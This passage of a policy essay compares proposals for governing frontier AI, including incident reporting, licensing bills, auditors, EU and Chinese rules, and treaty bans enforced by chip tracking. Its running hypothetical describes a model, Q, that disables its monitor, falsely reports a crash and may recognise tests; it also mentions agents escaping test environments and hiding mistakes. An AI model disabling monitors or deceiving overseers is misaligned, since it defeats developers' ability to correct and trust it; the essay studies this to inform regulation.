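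Trout accepts that private insurance cannot cover such risks and proposes that the government do so. Every developer above a compute threshold would pay a fee before each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought the run was. To encourage honest answers, the government would ask each expert to estimate the danger and predict the other experts' estimates, then pay more for estimates that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. A developer's answer would not count towards its own fee. The government could spend the money on safety research.

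Unlike Weil's damages, the fee would not depend on an accident happening first. Trout notes that a government could not pay out after extinction either, and calls the scheme a kind of tax. The payment method rewards experts for honesty, but they could still be wrong, and nobody could check their estimates against experience. To match the risk, the fee would have to be $800 million for a run with a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction, and $40 trillion for a run with a 1 in 2,000 chance. No developer could pay the larger fee, so it would amount to a refusal. But if experts set the fee too low, a rich company could buy permission for a run that a regulator would have stopped.

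### Learning from near misses

Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects within fifteen days, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the American government, asked for a similar system for AI. It would help most with unusual harms that users could recognise, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files. Experience with drugs suggests that it would miss many harms. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that typically about 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

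AI developers could do better because they can search the records of hosted models, but a regulator would still need to know which models shared a fault. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell warn that pooling reports is harder when people have modified a model in many different ways.

Accident reports come too late for a harm that can happen only once, so some of the most useful reports would concern near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake there. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA. In 1976 NASA began a confidential reporting system for all airlines. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can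 usually avoid a penalty.

Near misses have also exposed global dangers. In November 1979 American military computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training program by mistake. Officers checked with radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the military later moved such exercises to a separate site. Developers could get similar chances to repair a fault when AI agents leave their test environments or hide mistakes from their supervisors.

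People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. NASA managers saw damage to the shuttle's seals on several flights, and took the safe returns partly as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it. An AI company whose system escaped and was contained might likewise conclude that its safeguards work.

Weil's proposal could discourage developers from reporting near misses. Pilots report their mistakes because they expect protection, but under his rules a developer that admitted a near miss might owe billions of dollars if someone it had injured sued. Lawmakers could ease this conflict by reducing punitive damages for companies that report quickly and by punishing concealment much more heavily than the accident itself.

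As of late 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties in California and the European Union. Since January 2026, California has required them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count, because it injured nobody physically.

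Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to report within five days if someone steals a model's weights or the model copies itself out of the company's systems. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. The United States has no comparable federal duty, and none of these rules gives developers the protection that pilots have when they report a near miss.

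## Who should make the decision

A report of a near miss helps only if whoever receives it can act on it. The proposals for regulating AI would give that power to federal officials, an industry-funded body, private inspectors, judges, or the developers themselves. The easiest way to compare these decision-makers is to ask what each would do about the same model.

Suppose a developer has just trained a model, Q. It wants its engineers to use Q immediately to help build the next model, and it plans to release Q to the public in a month. In 400 runs of an ordinary programming test, Q twice switched off the software monitoring it and told the engineers that the monitor had crashed. The developer retrained Q, did not see the behaviour in another 400 runs of the same test, and believes it has repaired the fault. An outside tester suspects that Q has only learned to recognise the test. If the retraining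 had changed nothing and Q still switched off the monitor once in every 200 runs on average, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of 400 clean runs (0.995^400). Q has not hurt anyone so far, and nobody can say how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

### A public agency

An agency with the FDA's powers would have the easiest decision, because the developer would have to show that Q is safe and the agency would not have to prove that it is dangerous. The 400 clean runs would not be enough to show safety, since Q may recognise the test. Officials could refuse to approve Q until the developer had better evidence, such as a long clean record on real work under hidden monitors. They could also bar the developer's own engineers from using Q, if the law covered internal use.

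Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He modeled the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, as Salvador does in the plan for approval before training.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants the federal government to license AI companies as well as their products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which borrows from the national bank charter system. Congress would have to license any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority for a charter. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years. They would also have to demonstrate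 the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before releasing them. Inspectors could directly order a system shut down.

Q would probably fail at the second of these gates. The charter itself would do little about Q, since a well-run company can train a dangerous model. Congress is also an odd choice to judge the largest companies, because its members have no special knowledge of AI and depend on campaign money that such companies can supply. The framework does not define "AI company". Jayapal released it on 1 October 2026 and had not turned it into a bill by the end of November.

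### An industry-funded body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. It would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and might revise its tests every quarter. It would begin with tests designed with the developers and later write its own secret ones. Hassabis wants the industry to pay for most of the testing because he thinks only the industry can afford the staff and computing power. TechCentral reports that independent experts would hold most of the seats on the body's board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community.

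The body's testers would look for signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards, so they might well discover what Q had done to its monitor. The developer could ignore their verdict until the tests became compulsory. After that, a failure would keep Q off the American market, but the plan doesn't require approval for internal use. Q could therefore help build its successor during the review, which would last up to thirty days.

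Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies, a power that neither FINRA nor the FDA has. This power might be the most useful part of the plan if many models began to behave like Q. But American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Congress would probably have to authorise such coordination.

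FINRA's record is mixed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, despite warnings from informants years earlier. The fraud cost investors about $7 billion. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without enough supervision. A standards body that refused Q might likewise need a federal agency to confirm the refusal. The delay would be dangerous if Q could be on the market during the review, but harmless otherwise.

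Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example of self-regulation, although peer pressure seems to have worked best when a public regulator had already used its power to close a plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. Each owner knew that one more bad accident anywhere could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, recounts how it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The institute's pressure helped to force out the company's leaders only after the government shut the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty.

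### Private inspectors with a licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes another way to bring in expertise. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to meet it. Every developer would have to hire one. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licence of any that fell short.

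This arrangement suits harms that people can count. If the companies under one private regulator have twice as many accidents as those under the others, officials know which licence to review. For existential harm, every private regulator would have a perfect record until the first catastrophe, so officials could not tell a strict one from a lax one by its results.

A developer that can choose its inspector also has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose Q is dangerous, and five licensed firms each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. If the government picks the firm, the chance of a wrong pass is 10 per cent. If the developer can try one firm after another until one passes Q, the chance rises to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5), assuming the firms' errors are independent.

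In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Licensed inspectors of AI could work under the same rules, though rechecking their results would be harder, because no test for whether Q is deceiving people is as reliable as a probe in a chimney.

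California's SB 813, which became law in 2026, grew out of the idea of private regulators. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and less reason to fear lawsuits if the certificate was wrong.

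The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a federal draft of June 2026 under which the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would license "independent verification organizations". CAISI could revoke a licence for obsolete methods or a serious failure of independence, but nobody could sue an organisation for losses caused by a model it had audited. Immunity would make it easier to recruit inspectors, who could never pay for a catastrophe anyway, but losing the licence would then be almost the only penalty for careless work.

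### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The June draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would impose more duties on larger developers. According to BillTrack50, large developers would publish a plan for managing risk and undergo an independent audit every year. Licensed verifiers would also continuously assess the very largest developers.

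The bill does not require approval before a model is used or released. If Q's developer met these duties, it could start using Q at once and release it a month later. But the developer would have to report "critical safety incidents". The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that these include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, even if no harm follows, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Q lied about the monitor during a programming test, so its developer would probably have to report the lie to the government.

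Under the FRONTIER Act's strongest power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof, a court in Washington could review the order, and penalties would reach $10 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford the penalties for a while.

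PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An existential harm would far exceed that, but the risk from Q may not count as "imminent". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A bold Secretary might argue that the risk from Q is present even if the catastrophe is years away. A judge might well reply that two lies in 400 tests, followed by 400 clean tests, do not prove a present risk.

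Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Q's developer wants to use Q this way. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July version as still in committee.

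Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also create a "duty of care", requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. This would move some of the burden of proof to Q's developer, though "reasonable" is a lower standard than "safe". By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

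Another bill would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. That is longer than the 30 days in Trump's voluntary order of June but shorter than Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial.

The November elections changed the prospects of all these bills by giving Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. But Trump opposes most limits on the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, so a bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes. Before the new Congress meets on 3 January, Obernolte and other House Republicans hope to pass their own bill from the summer, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Republican bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. On 4 December, AP's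 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

### A judge

Anthropic has also written a bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. Politico revealed the bill on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each large developer and its models. If they found a sufficiently serious risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

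The judge could do so only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes these conditions as too lax. The threshold covers deaths that a model might cause, so the government would not have to wait for them to happen, though the headline may suggest otherwise. Any existential harm would exceed the threshold. The obstacle, as with the FRONTIER Act, is having to show that the danger is imminent.

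Commerce would have a hard time arguing a case about Q in court. Its lawyers would have two bad runs and a tester's suspicion, while the developer's lawyers would have a repair, 400 clean runs and engineers who know Q better than anyone else in the courtroom. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, and they often decide disputes between experts, but they cannot run their own tests. They decide on the evidence the two sides bring, and the developer owns most of it.

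A court's great advantage over an agency is that neither the president nor the AI industry can easily pressure it, because federal judges serve for life and AI companies don't fund their budget. Anthropic has reason to value this independence, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June without publishing the evidence. Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge first. The design resembles the rule for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*.

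Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also weaker than the agency Amodei called for in June. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition is not enough, since an auditor on a fixed fee may still want to be rehired. Assigning auditors at random would remove much of that motive.

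### The developer

As of December 2026, an employee of an American company usually decides whether the company may use Q. The companies' safety policies describe how they will make this decision, but the companies can rewrite those policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a policy is least dependable in a close race, when the company is under the most pressure to release.

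On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure that managers fix any problems. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

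If Q's developer kept these promises, several people outside the engineering team would learn about the monitor. That would help, and the accord applies during training, when Hassabis's tests would not. Yet nobody outside the company could stop Q. The directors on the committee could try, but they might fail. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. That dispute concerned the board's trust in Altman rather than the release of one model, but it showed that a board may be unable to enforce its decisions when staff and investors disagree with it.

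The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting an applicant's employees review its product. The FAA had authorised Boeing staff to do much of the aircraft's certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that pilots knew little about repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House committee later reported that 39 per cent of respondents to a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised staff had perceived undue pressure. Those staff had legal duties to the FAA, while a developer's internal reviewers of an AI model usually have no such duties to a regulator.

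The developer does have the best information and can act fastest, since it could take Q away from its engineers within minutes of seeing the test results. Under every other design, the developer would still have to carry out the order, so the practical question is who else should be able to give it.

### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union regulates the largest models without approving them. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the conditions for systemic risk, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict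 a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would be useful once Q was on sale in Europe. Before then, the Commission would probably have a notification and, if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice, perhaps a safety report that arrived around the time of release. The Commission could do little about Q's work inside an American company. Withdrawing Q from Europe would protect Europeans from harms such as bad medical advice, but not from a model that escaped in California.

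China comes closer to the FDA's approach. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice a company must register its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Under a national technical standard, applicants should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers are acceptable. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. China has a large AI industry, so requiring approval before launch evidently does not rule one out.

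But the standard mostly tests the content of a model's answers. It covers political content, discrimination and commercial violations, along with accuracy in sensitive uses. Q would pass if its answers were acceptable, because none of the questions would reveal what it did to its monitor. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese framework of September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, but the framework is only guidance.

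The table sets out the main designs. For the American proposals, it shows what their sponsors had made public by early December 2026.

| Design | Who decides | What triggers review | Who bears the burden of proof | Can it block release? | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter framework | Congress or a new authority for companies, federal officials for systems | Running an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Developer | Yes | Unclear |
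| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Benchmark scores | Developer, once the tests are compulsory | Not at first | No |
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulator | Set by government | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary, with court review | 10^26 operations for most duties, imminent catastrophic risk for an order | Government | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, by emergency order |
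| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Government | Yes | Apparently |
| Senate draft | Federal government, with court challenge | Most advanced capabilities | Undecided | Yes | Not stated |
| White House accord | Developer | Its own monitoring | Nobody, in law | Only the developer can | Partly |
| European Union | European Commission | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Mostly the Commission | Can restrict or withdraw, but does not approve in advance | Mostly not |
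| China | Cyberspace Administration | Public service that can influence opinion | Provider | Yes | No |

### Capture, expertise and access

Whoever makes the decision may come to serve the companies they regulate. In regulatory capture, an industry, through its own efforts, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The AI Now Institute lists capture among the main dangers of an FDA for AI, along with "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork without making anything safer. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials may spend so much time with company scientists that they come to see the risks in the same way.

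Critics of the FDA can point to its close ties with the drug industry. Fees from drug companies now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human medicines, and every five years the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 FDA reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for drug companies or advise them. A House investigation published in 2022 found that FDA staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email discussions with Biogen in a single year before the agency approved the company's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024.

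None of this proves that companies control the agency. A reviewer who hopes for a job in industry may want a reputation for rigour, and frequent meetings can improve a trial. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) also shows why an honest regulator may approve the drugs of large, established firms faster: it already knows more about these firms from their earlier applications. An AI regulator that approved OpenAI's models faster than a newcomer's might be captured, or might just have better evidence about OpenAI.

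Carpenter thinks the FDA's strongest protection is its reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010) he argues that the agency's authority depends on what doctors, scientists, journalists and members of Congress think of it, and that its officials know this. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide made the agency famous for protecting the public. Officials who later gave in to a company risked losing that reputation, which they valued more than the company's goodwill.

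An AI regulator would find it harder to earn such a reputation. Kelsey was proved right because other countries had approved thalidomide and everyone could see the results. If officials refused a model that would have ended the world, similar evidence would appear only if someone else released it, and by then it might be too late for the regulator's reputation to matter. Otherwise, the public would see only the benefits it had lost. Officials would have to build their reputation on smaller cases, by catching faults that a developer had missed and others could confirm.

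Reputation also works only if outsiders can see what the regulator does. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing models that his officials had drawn up under the June order. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process. Tests for cyberattacks may need to stay secret, but if the regulator also hides its standards and results, the public can't tell whether it is being rigorous or showing favouritism.

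A regulator would need money to hire experts. A scientist on the ordinary federal pay scale earns at most about $200,000 a year, while the leading AI companies pay some researchers many times that. The $100 million a year that House Republicans propose for CAISI is less than the cost of training one leading model in 2024. The industry funding Hassabis proposes would solve this, and so would a fee for each application, like the FDA's. To keep the companies from gaining influence through their payments, Congress could set the fee by law and send the money to a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that no company could cut off an inspector it disliked.

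Money would not make these institutions independent if the companies still controlled access. A drug reviewer can send inspectors to the hospitals that ran a trial and compare the firm's figures with patients' records. An outside tester of Q sees the version the developer provides, on the developer's computers, for as long as the developer allows. Apollo Research could study Claude Opus 4.6 before release because Anthropic invited it. A tester who relies on invitations has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Legal rights of access, such as the Commission now has in Europe, would help any of these institutions more than a change of leadership.

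### If the decision is wrong once

Q starts work inside the company on the first day, but Hassabis's tests, registration in China and most of the Commission's powers would apply only at release, a month later. The FRONTIER Act and apparently Anthropic's draft could reach Q earlier, but officials would first have to hear about the monitor and prepare a case. An agency whose permission was necessary for internal use could stop Q in time without proving anything, and so could a cautious developer. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This power would not help in a catastrophe that left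 nobody to give the order.

Even the strictest agency will sometimes make a mistake. If Biogen's drug should not have been approved, the mistake cost money and harmed some patients, but it ended. When the harm would be irreversible, it makes sense to require approval from two independent reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and that a reviewer wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe ones. As before, B is the benefit of a safe model and L the loss from a harmful one. If L is 1,000 times B, the expected loss from a single reviewer's false approvals is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000B, or 1B. With two reviewers, the chance of passing a dangerous model falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to 0.1B. The share of safe models refused rises from 10 to 19 per cent, but the additional lost benefits are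 only about 0.09B, a tenth of the reduction in expected loss.

For an ordinary product, with L equal to B, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.001B against the same loss of 0.09B, so a second reviewer would not be worth adding. Each country can reasonably rely on one agency to regulate drugs.

The benefit of having two reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. If a public agency and a private verifier both ran the developer's tests, with access that the developer controlled, they could both pass Q for the same bad reason. It would be better if one tested Q while the other tried to defeat the monitors, or if they hired people who disagreed about how dangerous such models are. Two American reviewers would still have no authority over a developer in another country, which is a matter for treaties.

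Stopping a model calls for the opposite rule. If a wrong release could be irreversible and a wrong pause causes a delay of a few weeks, then any one of several people should be able to order a pause, and a restart should need the agreement of more than one. Anthropic's draft lets the developer release Q without anyone else's agreement, but a halt would usually need an evaluator to report the danger, the Commerce Department to go to court and a judge to agree. If each of them did the right thing nine times in ten, a dangerous model would keep running in about 27 per cent of cases.

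## Bans and treaties for systems that no test can clear

National drug regulators can work separately because a drug sold in one country mostly affects people there. West German pharmacies had been selling thalidomide for almost three years when Richardson-Merrell asked Frances Kelsey to approve it for the United States. Those sales did Americans hardly any harm, and Kelsey's caution did nothing to protect people in West Germany.

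A model that could cause existential harm would endanger everybody, whichever country allowed its training. Suppose developers in four countries each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in a given year. If one country's regulator eliminates the risk from its own developer, its citizens still face about three-quarters of the original danger, and possibly all of it if the developer moves abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

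Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about loss of control to AI for two decades. They want governments to ban the most dangerous class of AI systems worldwide until people know how to build them safely. Unlike approval regulation, which lets a developer apply at any time, such a ban would have no application process.

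### What each ban would forbid

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The FDA doesn't require public support before approving a drug, but the requirement makes sense for a risk that nobody can opt out of. The Statement does not define superintelligence, though, or include a method of catching anyone who builds it.

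Cohen, Russell and their colleagues proposed in 2024 to ban only long-term planning agents above some level of ability, because they think tests of such agents are either dangerous or uninformative. Governments would also control the resources needed to build one. Under this narrower ban, a highly capable system that only answered questions could remain legal. But officials would have to decide whether a given model plans over long periods, which even its developer may not know.

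*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, combines approval with a ban. Aguirre worries about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be superhuman at that task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have to a high degree. Systems with all three would need extensive guarantees of safety before development and again before deployment, and their developers would be strictly liable for harm. A developer with good enough evidence could proceed, but only below a ceiling of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it. No evidence from a single developer could lift that ceiling.

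Drafts of a treaty with a similar ceiling go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which took some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is stricter and would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anybody could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the treaty, nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

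They would also forbid research that makes general models more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, although they admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea". Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Without such a ban, better algorithms could make the limit on computing ineffective. If they keep cutting the computing needed by about two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and a developer could then train it without breaking the limit. A single invention can also equal several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

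### Finding a hidden training run

Any government that signed such a treaty would want to know that the others were not training models in secret. Scher and colleagues would check this mainly by tracking chips. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that frontier training needs, so officials could follow new ones from the factory. They would use sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from employees and inspections at short notice to search for older ones. Their treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

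A rough calculation shows how thorough the search would have to be. If an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half of its peak speed at low precision, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations. That is a reasonable margin, although they could pass 10^22 in about a week. A thousand would reach 10^24 in less than twelve days. A thousand chips cost about $31 million and use only one or two megawatts of power, which an electricity company would not notice among ordinary factories and offices. The chips need not be in one building, since in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on computers spread over three continents.

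To enforce a treaty, inspectors would have to account for nearly every AI chip, and nobody has come close to doing that. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. A treaty, unlike those controls, would have China's cooperation, but a government that wanted to cheat would need to hide only a small fraction of that number.

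Arms control offers mixed evidence. Iraq accepted international nuclear inspections in the 1980s, but inspectors visited only the sites it declared and did not discover its large secret uranium programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. They later gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites, much like the short-notice inspections in the MIRI draft. Iraq still had no bomb when inspectors found its programme, despite years of work, whereas a hidden training run could finish in less than two weeks.

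The ban on research would be even harder to check, because an idea may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues propose that governments interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They consider this practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people until around the end of the Cold War. The treaty had no inspections, but the programme shows that a determined state can keep many scientists quiet for a long time.

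Aguirre hopes that security features built into chips, like those that lock a stolen phone, could enforce his ceiling. These features might block a chip from joining a training run that exceeded the ceiling. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors with physical access to the chips will be necessary at first, because the technical substitutes are immature and a chip's owner could decline to install an update.

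Both schemes would still catch many violations, since a company that wanted to sell a forbidden model would have to show it to customers. They would be least effective against a government that wanted the model for its own use. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

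### Who could lift the ban

A drug firm whose application fails can apply again when it has better data. The proposed bans vary in how clearly they provide for anything similar. The Statement sets two conditions for lifting its ban but names nobody to judge whether they have been met. Aguirre would leave the decision to humanity as a whole, which in practice means an international agreement to raise the ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could later admit others.

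Scher and colleagues suggest conditions the council might ask for. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would need a years-long record of solving problems and would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse. A globally monitored project would then develop the technology carefully. All this might take decades.

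Consensus is an imperfect safeguard because experts can agree on a faulty argument, as those who approved the American particle collider did. If Cohen and colleagues are right about tests, experts also should not be persuaded by the usual evidence, a long record of good behaviour, when they judge planning agents. The council would have to rely on theory, on methods for reading a model's internal workings, or on experiments with weaker systems.

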